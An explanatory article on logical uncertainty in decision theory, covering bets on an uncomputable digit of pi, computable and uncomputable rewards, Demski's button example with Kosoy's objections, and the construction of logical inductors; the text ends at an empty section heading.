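# Rewards that depend on unknown mathematical facts

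## A bet on a distant digit of pi

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. Most of the theory deals with ignorance about the world, such as whether it will rain or which horse will win. An agent can also be ignorant of mathematical facts. It may know the exact definition of a number but not its value, because calculating it would take too long. When a reward depends on such a number, standard decision theory offers no method the agent can use. Statisticians and philosophers have known of this problem since about 1950. Since the 2010s, it has also been a topic in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and choice.

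The usual example is a digit of pi far beyond any that people have computed. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) offer an agent two options. Option A pays the 10^100th binary digit of pi, so the agent gets 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Option B pays 0.6 whatever the digit is. The agent knows what pi is and the terms of the bet. Most people would take B, reasoning that nobody can do better than guess the digit, so A is worth about 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues agree, provided that the digits really are unpredictable for anyone with limited computing power, but it is hard to find a theory that gives this answer.

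The payment in this bet is a reward, a number that the agent receives after a choice and is meant to make large. A utility function is broader. It assigns a number to each way the world could be, whether or not the agent ever observes that number. For an agent that cares only about the payment, utility and reward are the same here. Decision theorists compare options with uncertain results by their expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. If p is the probability that the digit is 1, option A has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and option B has an expected utility of 0.6. A is the better choice exactly when p is above 0.6, so the decision depends on what p should be.

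The case for calculating this way rests on theorems about consistency. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces their history. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability for a claim as the price at which that person would bet on it. They proved that such bets are coherent, meaning that no opponent can combine them into a guaranteed loss, if and only if the prices obey the laws of probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences follow certain axioms behaves as if maximising a utility function. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage combined the two approaches and derived both the probabilities and the utilities from a person's preferences.

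None of this causes trouble if option A pays out on a tossed coin hidden under a cup. The agent gives heads a probability of one half, values A at 0.5 and takes B. Perhaps it should treat the digit the same way when choosing an option, but its ignorance of the digit is of a different kind. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. A person who knows which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, or the person may know the input but not have had time to work out the result, for example because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even.

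Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, so the agent has to look at the coin to resolve it. Uncertainty about the digit is logical, which means that more thinking can reduce it without any new observation. In practice the two usually occur together. A traveller planning a route through fifty cities may be unsure about the traffic and also about which route is shortest, even with a map in hand. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this kind of route planning, as well as judgements about whether an encryption method is safe, which can depend on unsettled mathematical claims. The digit of pi is a convenient stand-in for such problems because it involves no empirical uncertainty.

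### Programs and proofs

A logical fact is one that follows from definitions and rules of inference alone, such as the value of a particular digit of pi.

A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, and it *halts* if it eventually stops. A number is *computable* if some program that halts can calculate it to any accuracy requested. Pi is computable, and so is each of its binary digits. Because pi is irrational, its binary expansion never settles into an endless run of zeros or ones, so a close enough approximation always determines the digit. In the abstract printed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that knows a programming language and a program but does not know what the program outputs. The agent is in this position, because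 it could write a correct program for the digit in a few minutes but does not know what that program would output.

A *formal proof* is a finite chain of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A machine can therefore check the proof without understanding it. Such proofs can be enormous. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of code in the language Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small core program called the kernel checks the proof by testing each step against basic logical axioms.

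When a program halts with some output, anyone can rewrite the record of its steps as a formal proof that it gives that output. So one of the two statements "the 10^100th binary digit of pi is 1" and "the 10^100th binary digit of pi is 0" has a formal proof from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. Nobody knows which, and the only known way to find out is a calculation too long for anyone to finish.

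### Why the digit cannot have a probability of one half

The existence of that proof rules out the obvious answer, p = 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues give the argument, and they trace awareness of the problem back to at least a 1950 book by I. J. Good. The argument relies on one law of probability, which is that if A implies B, then the probability of A is at most the probability of B. The law is hard to dispute, since B holds in every case where A holds.

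Suppose that the digit is 1. Let A be the statement that 1 + 1 = 2 and let B be the statement that the digit is 1. B follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so A cannot be true while B is false. This means that A implies B, so the probability of A is at most the probability of B. The agent is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so A has probability 1, and B must too. If the digit is instead 0, the same steps give probability 1 to the statement that the digit is 0, which leaves 0 for B. In both cases, the agent cannot give B a probability of one half.

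The result does not depend on that particular law. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) starts from three different axioms: a trivially true statement has probability 1; equivalent statements have equal probabilities; and the probability of X is the probability of "X and Y" plus the probability of "X and not Y". Given the axioms of arithmetic, every provable statement is equivalent to a trivially true one, so by the second axiom it has probability 1. These rules leave room for doubt only about statements that the axioms of arithmetic leave undecided, and those axioms determine every digit of pi.

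The betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that the digit is 0 and that the agent has paid 0.5 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the digit is 1. A ticket on a coin toss would pay out in some possible case, but this ticket pays out in none, because arithmetic in which the digit is 1 would contradict itself. The agent is therefore incoherent by the standard of Ramsey and de Finetti, because it has accepted a guaranteed loss, even though nobody alive could have told it that the loss was guaranteed.

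*Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, describes an odd consequence of giving each answer a probability of one half anyway. One of the answers is false, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the false answer implies that the agent will win a billion dollars by taking the bet. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the probability of winning a billion dollars is at least one half. The agent should then be willing to pay $500 million for a bet that can never return more than a small prize. An agent that assigns one half to each answer therefore has to choose carefully which of the ordinary rules for combining probabilities to give up.

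This all results from assuming *logical omniscience*, which means that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Textbook probability theory makes this assumption without listing it as an axiom, by requiring that equivalent statements get equal probabilities or that a coherent bettor avoid every loss that logic guarantees. The bet on pi is trivial for a logically omniscient agent, which takes A if the digit is 1 and B if it is 0. For any other agent, Oesterheld and colleagues complain, the theory's only instruction is to calculate the digit first.

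In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage observed that to comply fully with his own theory, someone who had to "risk money on a remote digit of π" would "have to compute that digit", even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year and agreed that the difficulty was entirely general.

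Mathematicians still assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements, even though the standard rules of probability forbid it. In Yuan's example, a reasonable estimate of the chance that a large number N is prime, before trying any divisions, is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. For a number near 10^100, that is about 1 in 230. Any such number is either prime or not, and a fairly short computation would settle it, yet a person who bet at those odds on many such numbers would do well. The practice therefore seems sound, but it still lacks an explanation.

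### How far anyone can calculate

Savage worried about the cost of computing a digit of pi, but computing the 10^100th digit is not feasible. The record for computing pi is 314 trillion decimal digits, which the technology website StorageReview reached at the end of 2025. *Can π generate itself?* (Razeto and Rossi, 2026) describes the machine as a single server with 384 processor cores and forty solid-state drives, which ran for about 102 days. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) gives the run time as nearly 110 days and the previous record as 300 trillion digits, from April 2025.

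The record computation of pi reached 314 trillion decimal digits, or about 10^15 binary digits. The digit in the bet is 10^85 times further out. The record was 100 trillion decimal digits in 2022, so it roughly tripled in three or four years. If that pace could continue, the record would reach the digit in the bet in some six centuries, but the computed digits would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe well before then.

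There is a way to skip the storage. In 1996 David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe showed how to calculate a particular hexadecimal (base 16) digit of pi without the ones before it, and, as Eurasia Review's *Pi* recounts, they reached the ten-billionth. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four binary ones, so the method serves for the bet. Their formula writes pi as a sum over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on of

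(1/16^k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)].

Multiplying the sum by 16^n shifts the expansion n places to the left, so the wanted digit is the first one after the point. Everything before the point can be dropped, so each of the first n terms requires only the remainder when the power of 16 is divided by 8k+1 (or 8k+4, and so on). A computer can find that remainder quickly without writing out the full power. Later terms shrink so fast that only a few are needed, and the memory required stays very small.

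The calculation still has to process about n terms, one after another or in parallel, and n is about 2.5 × 10^99 for the digit in the bet. A machine that processed 10^18 terms a second, on the scale of the largest supercomputers, would take more than 10^81 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

No known method is fast enough to find the digit, but a faster one may exist. Oesterheld and colleagues report that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in less time than it takes to count to n.

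### Whether the digits are evenly spread

The natural argument for p = 0.5 is that ones and zeros occur equally often in the binary digits of pi. Mathematicians usually discuss this in terms of a stronger property. A number is *normal* in base b if every block of k digits occurs with long-run frequency 1/b^k. In binary, each digit then occurs half the time, each pair of digits a quarter of the time, and so on. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost all real numbers are normal, but nobody has proved that pi is normal in any base.

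The normality of pi still appears to be unproven, although other old problems have been solved in quick succession. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts the Riemann hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September 2026. *Abelian-normal decimal expansions* (2026) still lists the normality of pi as a major open problem, and in early December 2026 Eurasia Review described it as something that mathematicians suspect.

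The statistical evidence that pi's digits behave like random ones is good. Razeto and Rossi treated the 314 trillion digits as random numbers, turned them into about 22 trillion points in a square, and counted how many fell inside a quarter circle. From that share they estimated pi as 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. The estimate is 1.4 standard errors from the true value, which is ordinary for a random source. In April 2026, Michael Kleber found that all ten trillion possible blocks of thirteen decimal digits have appeared by about the 294.4 trillionth place. A random stream would need about 305 trillion places on average, give or take 13 trillion. Both tests concern decimal digits, while the bet is on a binary one, and a number can be normal in one base without being normal in another. Still, no one has found a bias in pi's digits in either base.

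Even a proof that pi is normal would not establish p = 0.5. As Yuan points out, the 10^100th digit is one particular digit that nobody drew at random. Normality is a property of the whole infinite expansion, so replacing the first 10^100 digits with zeros would not change whether the number is normal. The digits of a normal number can also be easy to predict. In 1933 David Champernowne showed that the decimal 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal in base 10, and a person can work out its 10^100th digit by hand.

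The bet requires the digits to be *pseudorandom*, meaning that they are fixed by a rule but can't be predicted better than chance with the computing power available. Champernowne's number clearly fails that test. Pi has passed so far, since nobody has found a shortcut. The case for treating option A as worth a half rests on that record and on the statistics, not on a theorem.

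## Which mathematical facts a reward can refer to

The 10^100th digit of pi is unknown only because calculating it would take too long. A machine with enough time would finish the calculation, and the bet could then pay out. For some other mathematical facts, no amount of time guarantees an answer, so someone who promised to pay according to such a fact may never learn what they owe.

Nobody can pay a reward until some person or machine has established the fact it depends on, whereas a utility function can depend on a fact that nobody ever learns. The reward's designer therefore has to add rules for establishing the fact, and those rules often change what the reward is for.

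### Ways of settling a fact

Some facts are quick to compute. Suppose a reward is 1 if 1,000,003 is prime and 0 if it is not. A number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so trying the 168 primes below 1,000 is enough. None of them divides 1,000,003, so the reward is 1. The designer needs to provide little more than enough time for the divisions. If the agent has a very tight time limit, the reward becomes a test of speed.

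The distant digit of pi is defined just as exactly, but nobcan work out the payment. The designer can set a deadline and a default payment, d, which the agent gets if nobody has found the digit by then. Let q be the probability that someone finds it in time, and treat the two possible digits as equally likely. The bet is then worth q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × d. Since q is practically zero, the bet is worth d whatever the digit is, and the agent should prefer it to a certain 0.6 exactly when d is above 0.6.

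If the digit is near enough that somebody might compute it, the default also affects whether they publish the result. If the default is 1, an agent that finds a 0 does best to keep it secret until the deadline. If the default is 0, an agent that finds a 1 will want to publish it, but an agent that finds a 0 gains nothing by publishing.

A search can confirm some facts but never refute them. Suppose the reward is 1 if a run of 1,000 consecutive ones occurs anywhere in the binary digits of pi, and 0 otherwise. A program can generate the digits in order and halt when it finds such a run, which settles the question. If it hasn't halted after a century, the run may still lie further on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call a quantity *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that never fall and that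 converge on the true value. This reward qualifies because the estimate is 0 until the run turns up and 1 from then on, but nobody can tell from the search whether an estimate of 0 is final.

Limiting this reward to a fixed number of digits makes it computable, but can also reverse its likely value. If the binary digits of pi behave like coin tosses, a run of 1,000 ones is certain to occur somewhere, after about 2 × 10^301 digits on average. The original reward is therefore almost certainly 1, while a reward that counts only the first 10^15 digits is almost certainly 0.

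The designer can instead accept formal proofs, but must then choose a proof system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. If the run exists, the system can prove that it does, just as it can prove the result of any program that halts. If the run does not exist, the axioms may be too weak to prove that. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind that covers ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. The designer still needs a default reward in case the system can't settle the question, and the reward now depends on what the chosen axioms can prove.

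For other facts, a search cannot settle the question either way. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 5 and 7 do (Quanta Magazine, *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems*, 2019). No finite search can show that the pairs continue forever, however many it finds, or that they have run out, however long it goes without finding one. A proof might settle the question.

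Mathematicians have been working towards a proof of the twin prime conjecture by showing that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some limit, then lowering that limit. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) recounts the progress. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved the result for a limit of 70 million, and within a year others had reduced it to 246. In the summer of 2026 a mathematician named Stadlmann reached 240, the company Axiom Math then reached 212, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached 186. The conjecture was still unproved that September.

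A reward for the twin prime conjecture therefore needs a proof system, a deadline and a default value. Suppose the reward is 1 if the conjecture is proved by the deadline and 0 otherwise. An agent that is certain the conjecture is true, but thinks the probability of a proof in time is only 0.3, should value the reward at 0.3. The expected reward depends mostly on whether mathematicians and their machines will find a proof in time.

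Real prizes add more conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems. Under its rules (2022), it can award a prize only if a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted the solution, which the institute judges at its own discretion. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two organisations behind the Lean language and its mathematical library certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, on 21 November 2026, a day after its release, but that the institute had not decided whether to pay.

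Mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But the prize is for a published and accepted proof, so anyone who had valued it by the probability that the hypothesis was true would have made a large mistake. A designer who wanted to pay sooner could use a proof checker instead, and the reward would then go to whatever the checker accepts.

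Logicians grade facts like these by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. The run of ones needs only "there is a place where the run begins". The twin prime conjecture needs two layers: "for every number, there is a larger pair". *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) applies this grading to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. The best total reward that AIXI can expect is generally at the same two-layer level as the twin prime conjecture. If the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime, the grade is lower. The value is still not computable, but a program can then make a series of guesses that converges on it, though there is no way to determine how close any particular guess is.

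### Why a computable utility function is continuous

Replacing rewards with a utility function over entire histories of the world has the same difficulty if the agent must be able to calculate that function.

An endless string of bits, for example one bit a day, can represent a history, and a function U can assign a utility to each string. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) define such a function as computable if a machine that reads the string can print a sequence of fractions whose nth term is within 1/2^n of the true value. The machine prints each fraction after reading only finitely many bits, because it could never finish reading the whole string.

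Suppose a program can calculate U to within any margin ε > 0. Given a history, it prints a number and halts after finitely many steps, so it reads only finitely many bits, say the first N. Given another history with the same first N bits, it goes through the same steps and prints the same number. Both utilities are within ε of that number, so they differ by at most 2ε. U is therefore *continuous*, which means that histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities.

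A single N is enough for all histories. Otherwise, for any limit, there would be a history on which the program reads past it. One could then build a history bit by bit, always choosing a next bit after which the program might still read arbitrarily far, and the program would never halt on that history. Yang and colleagues explain that a program can also compute N for any given margin.

Discounting is a common way to achieve this. If an agent can get a reward of at most 1 a day, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, everything after the first 66 days adds less than 0.01 to the total. Discounting can also produce a computable reward from the twin primes. Let the reward be the sum of 1/2^n over every n such that n and n + 2 are both prime. The total is about 0.156746, and all the pairs after 17 and 19 together contribute less than four billionths. But this reward depends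 almost entirely on the four smallest pairs, so it is practically the same whether or not there are infinitely many pairs.

### The button

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) describes an agent with a button that it may press on any day. The agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. The reward is not discounted, so the day makes no difference, and on any given day the agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow. But if it waits forever, it gets −10. This is a version of the *procrastination paradox*.

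We can write a history as a sequence of digits, with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. Any history with a 1 in it, such as 000100…, has a utility of 10. The history 0000…, in which the agent never presses the button, has a utility of −10.

Suppose a program could calculate this utility to within 1 for every history. On the history 0000… it would have to halt and print a number no higher than −9. By then it would have read only finitely many zeros, say N. On a history that starts with N zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same N zeros and print the same number, but the correct utility is 10. So no such program exists. The same argument works for any margin smaller than 10, but with a margin of exactly 10, a program can print 0 every time.

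*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) bounds a utility function above and below using only a finite part of the history. For the button, the bounds are −10 and 10 after one zero and stay there after a trillion zeros. A single 1, which records a press, raises the lower bound to 10. The estimate can therefore start at −10 and rise to 10 if a press occurs, which makes the button's utility lower semicomputable, like the reward for a run of ones in pi.

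Knowing the agent's program would not always help. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a *policy* (a rule that specifies an action after every possible history) that runs another program in the background. The policy waits while that program runs and acts a single time if the program halts. Each day's action takes only a finite time to work out, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether every program halts. So if acting is worth more than waiting for ever, no single algorithm can approximate the value of every computable policy. An algorithm might still be able to choose a good policy from a more limited set.

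A designer can make the button's reward computable in at least two ways. One is to set a deadline, so that the agent gets 10 only if it presses the button within 365 days. The other is to give −10 + 20 × 0.99^t for a press on day t and −10 for never pressing. This function is continuous because the reward for a very late press is almost the same as for never pressing. For example, the reward for a press on day 1,000 is about −9.999. Both versions give the agent a reason to care about when it presses the button, which Demski's original did not.

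Demski mentions the St Petersburg paradox as another case with a similar structure. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^n if that happens on toss n. After any number of tails, the prize still has no upper limit, so a program that had read only those tosses could not give an accurate value.

### Giving up the utility function

Demski takes preferences like those in the button example seriously and rejects the assumptions that exclude them. Someone who thinks that utility functions should be computable can conclude that such preferences are illegitimate. Demski opposes *reductive utility*, the view that beliefs are about worlds and that utility is a computable function of worlds, and replaces it with a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s.

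In reductive utility, a world is roughly one complete physical configuration of the universe, down to its smallest parts. Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, beliefs are about *events*, such as "there is a chair in this room" or "I press the button today", which the agent can combine using "and", "or" and "not". A world would be an event so specific that no further detail could be added. The framework does not need worlds, and its axioms assume that every event can be made more specific.

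If utility is a function of worlds, a complete description of a world must determine its utility. An agent that cares about beauty then needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. It finds the expected utility of an event by averaging over all the worlds in which the event happens. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework assigns a value directly to each event instead, and requires only that these values fit together. If P is the agent's probability, V is its value, and A and B are events that cannot both happen, then

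V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The value of a vague event is therefore a weighted average of the values of the more specific events that make it up, and the agent never has to evaluate an entire world.

The usual argument for computability is that an agent must be able to use its utility function in its calculations. Demski replies that it needs to calculate only the values of events, and to update them as it learns more. Suppose that the agent with the button starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press it, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that it never will has risen to 2^n / (2^n + 1), and its expected utility is

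10 × (1 − 2^n) / (1 + 2^n).

This is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and −9.98 after ten. The event "I press the button today" has a value of 10 throughout, so the agent presses it immediately. Every number in this calculation is easy to compute, even though no program can compute the utility of every history.

Demski later acknowledged having combined three separate points into a false choice between two views, and credited Jeffrey with most of the ideas. A person could accept that utility is a function of worlds and still allow it to be uncomputable. Demski claims that accepting an uncomputable utility function would be strange on the reductive view but natural if values belong to events.

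### Kosoy's replies

In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that an agent should be able to care about things other than the smallest parts of the universe. But Kosoy thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers only a hint of how this would work, and prefers a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps a form of utility function. Kosoy disagrees with Demski more directly about uncomputable utilities.

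Kosoy objected in the discussion of the post that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no optimal policy. Demski's button example does have one, because pressing the button on day 1 earns the maximum of 10. But Wyeth and Hutter give an example that has none, in which an agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step would always earn more, but never acting earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy always exists in their setting if the utility function is continuous.

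Demski responded by giving up on perfect policies and looking for a limit on how much the agent loses. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent that acts at step 100 falls short of the best possible result by only 0.01. This seems reasonable for that game, but a designer must decide what loss is acceptable, and Demski conceded that such limits are harder to establish for utility than for beliefs.

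Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Researchers do not yet fully understand agents with computable ones, and Kosoy would rather study that simpler case thoroughly before deciding which generalisations are worthwhile. Demski wants a theory that covers every coherent set of preferences, so that it excludes none that people actually have. The button is easy to understand as a preference, but it is less clear whether anyone has such a preference, with no impatience at all over an infinite future.

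Kosoy's most technical objection is that the values of events may be uncomputable too. Demski's calculation worked because it started with convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that someone chooses a program at random, tossing a coin for each bit of its code, and that a press occurs on day n if and only if the program halts after exactly n steps. For any day, an observer can calculate the probability that the press has occurred by then by running every possible program for that many steps. The probability that it *ever* occurs is the probability that a random program halts, called *Chaitin's constant*. If this constant is c, the expected utility is 20c − 10.

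No program can calculate c to arbitrary accuracy, because such a program would solve Turing's halting problem. Someone who could calculate c accurately enough could find out whether any given program of k bits halts. They would run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have halted, until the total is less than 1/2^k below c. The coin tosses produce the given program with probability 1/2^k, so if it halted after that point, it would push the total above c, which is impossible. If it has not halted by then, it never will.

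This example shows that expected utility can be uncomputable even when the probabilities for each day are computable. Demski claimed only that expected utilities can sometimes be computable when the utility function is not, and the button calculation proves that. The remaining disagreement is about how often this happens in cases that matter, and neither side has an estimate.

Demski's preferred approach uses logical induction, a method of revising probabilities for mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them too badly. It does not depend on exact expected values. Utility is then a *logically uncertain variable*, a quantity with a definite mathematical definition whose value the agent does not yet know. In the simple button example, an agent with any doubt about its future behaviour presses the button immediately, since waiting gains it nothing.

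When waiting does bring some benefit, Demski concedes that the agent could procrastinate for ever. Each day it might expect to press the button later, take the benefit of one more day's delay, and never press it. Logical induction does not guarantee that beliefs about uncomputable questions, such as whether an agent will ever stop procrastinating, converge on the truth. The agent's confidence that it will press the button "on some day" is also consistent with the usual axioms of arithmetic, even if it does not press it on any ordinary day. Demski compares this confidence to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number but do not contradict those axioms.

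Demski writes that people might strongly object if a system they had built behaved like this, and regards it as a possible alignment problem, meaning a failure of the system to do what people want. In the discussion with Kosoy, Demski suggested that correcting it would require human judgement, with someone looking at what the agent was doing and telling it to press the button.

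## Estimating a reward that cannot yet be calculated

An agent that can bet on the 10^100th binary digit of pi needs a probability that the digit is 1. The ordinary laws of probability allow only 0 or 1, and the agent cannot tell which is right. A usable theory has to relax those laws without letting the agent pick any number it likes. Philosophers began relaxing them in the 1960s. Logical induction, which came half a century later, lets the agent learn its probabilities from other mathematical facts. Demski's account of utility relies on this method.

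### Relaxing the laws of probability

In 1967, Ian Hacking answered Savage by holding people only to the consequences they have worked out. On his account, the rule that a statement cannot be more probable than anything it implies applies to a person only once they know of the implication. Similarly, a statement is possible for someone who does not know it is false, even if its falsehood follows from other things they know.

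Nobody has calculated the digit in the bet, so both answers are possible in Hacking's sense. Calculating it would rule out one answer and move the probability to 0 or 1. Until then, the rules allow a probability of one half, but they also allow 0.01 or 0.99. The agent knows that exactly one answer is true, so its probabilities for the two should add up to 1, but nothing determines how to divide that total. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes this objection to all proposals that suspend the rule until someone proves the implication.

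*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) describes two existing answers to Savage and adds a third. The first drops the requirement that a person who has probabilities for some statements also has them for every combination of those statements. The second uses I. J. Good's "statistician's stooge", an assistant who sees all the evidence and passes on only part of it. Such an assistant could write the digit on a slip of paper and tell the agent only that it came from a long list of equally common zeros and ones. One half would then be a coherent probability for either value. But the agent would be ignoring its knowledge that the list is the expansion of pi, and a probability is supposed to rest on all the available evidence.

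Seidenfeld and colleagues propose accepting that the agent is incoherent and measuring by how much. A *rate of incoherence* compares the loss an opponent could guarantee with the size of the bets. Suppose the agent will buy or sell, at 0.5, a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 1. An opponent who knew the digit could sell the ticket if it is 0 or buy the ticket if it is 1, and would win 0.5 either way. At a price of 0.9, the opponent would win 0.9 if the digit is 0 and 0.1 if it is 1. An agent minimizing its worst possible rate would therefore choose 0.5.

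That answer looks right, but the reasoning ignores how often each digit occurs. It would also give 0.5 for a single ticket on a decimal digit being a 7, even though about a tenth of the known digits are sevens. The actual rate depends on the digit, so the agent cannot calculate it. Someone who has examined a million digits of pi should be able to use them to estimate another digit, and neither Hacking's rules nor a rate of incoherence explains how.

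### Statements as shares

In logical induction, a reasoner posts a price for each mathematical statement and revises the prices every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of one half. A "day" is a round of calculation, and later rounds may take longer.

The reasoner also has access to a *deductive process*, a program that adds proved statements to a growing list. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters. Such a process is reliable but slow. If it could prove the digit in the bet only by writing out the known calculation, it would need more than 10^99 days.

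A *trader* is a program that produces a plan each day for how many shares of each statement to buy or sell at any given prices. It is *efficient* if the time it takes to write the plan for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^10. An efficient trader can do more work every day, but it cannot keep up with a calculation that gets ten times longer each day.

The plan must also be continuous, so that a small change in price changes the order only slightly. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why using a share in the statement "the price of this share is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the share is worth $1 and traders should buy it. If the price is 50 cents or more, the share is worthless and they should sell it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, whereas a continuous plan that buys at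 one price and sells at another must have a price in between at which it does not trade.

On any given day, nobody knows what all the shares are worth. The definition therefore covers every way of labelling statements true or false that agrees with the statements proved so far and obeys the elementary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives a possible net worth for the trader. A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible net worths, over all days and all permitted labellings, are bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

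Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the statement on day 20, the trader's net worth is lowest on day 19, when it could be −$9.50 because all 19 shares might be worthless. From day 20 onwards every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader is $10 ahead on day 20 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. The trader risks less than $10 for unlimited gains, so these prices fail the criterion.

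A trader can profit even if nobody ever proves or disproves the statements it buys shares in. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two statements that can't be proved, though it can be proved that at least one of them is true. Ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents cost $5, and together they are worth at least $10. A trader that could repeat this deal indefinitely would exploit the prices.

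The criterion rules out only losses that an efficient trader can keep inflicting without limit. Ramsey and de Finetti's betting argument was stricter, because it counted an agent as irrational for any loss that logic guaranteed, including losses that only someone who knew the digit could inflict. An efficient trader may have the right digit written into its program by luck. It can then profit on that ticket until the proof arrives and the price moves to the truth, but the criterion allows this loss because it is limited.

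### Finding the prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and the prices must be ones that none of them can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices exist for any deductive process by describing an algorithm that calculates them.

The algorithm first lists the traders by going through every pair of a program and a time limit. It runs each program until its limit and treats it as making no trades if it has not produced a valid plan by then. Every efficient trader appears on this list. The kth trader starts on day k, so the algorithm handles only finitely many traders on any one day.

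The algorithm then combines the traders into a single "trading firm". Without budgets, one trader's losses might cancel out another's gains, so the algorithm gives the traders budgets and scales down any order that could overspend them. It runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget b, and divides the orders of the kth trader's copy by 2^(k+b). Together, the copies can lose at most the sum of b/2^(k+b) over every k and b, which is $2. If some trader could exploit the prices, a copy with a large enough budget could too. Its gains would still be unlimited after the division, so the firm would also exploit the prices.

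Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. One rule for adjusting prices is to raise each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, and then replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Because the firm's plan is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit whichever statements are true.

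Suppose the firm has two traders interested in a statement. At a price of x, one buys 0.1 − x shares and the other buys 0.3 − x, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 0.4 − 2x shares, which is zero when the price is 0.2. The market settles at this price, the average of their two estimates, because one trader sells as much as the other buys.

A program might not be able to write the exact prices as fractions, so the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. The firm's total gain over all days is then at most $1. Since the firm does not exploit these prices, no efficient trader does.

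### Learning how often a digit occurs

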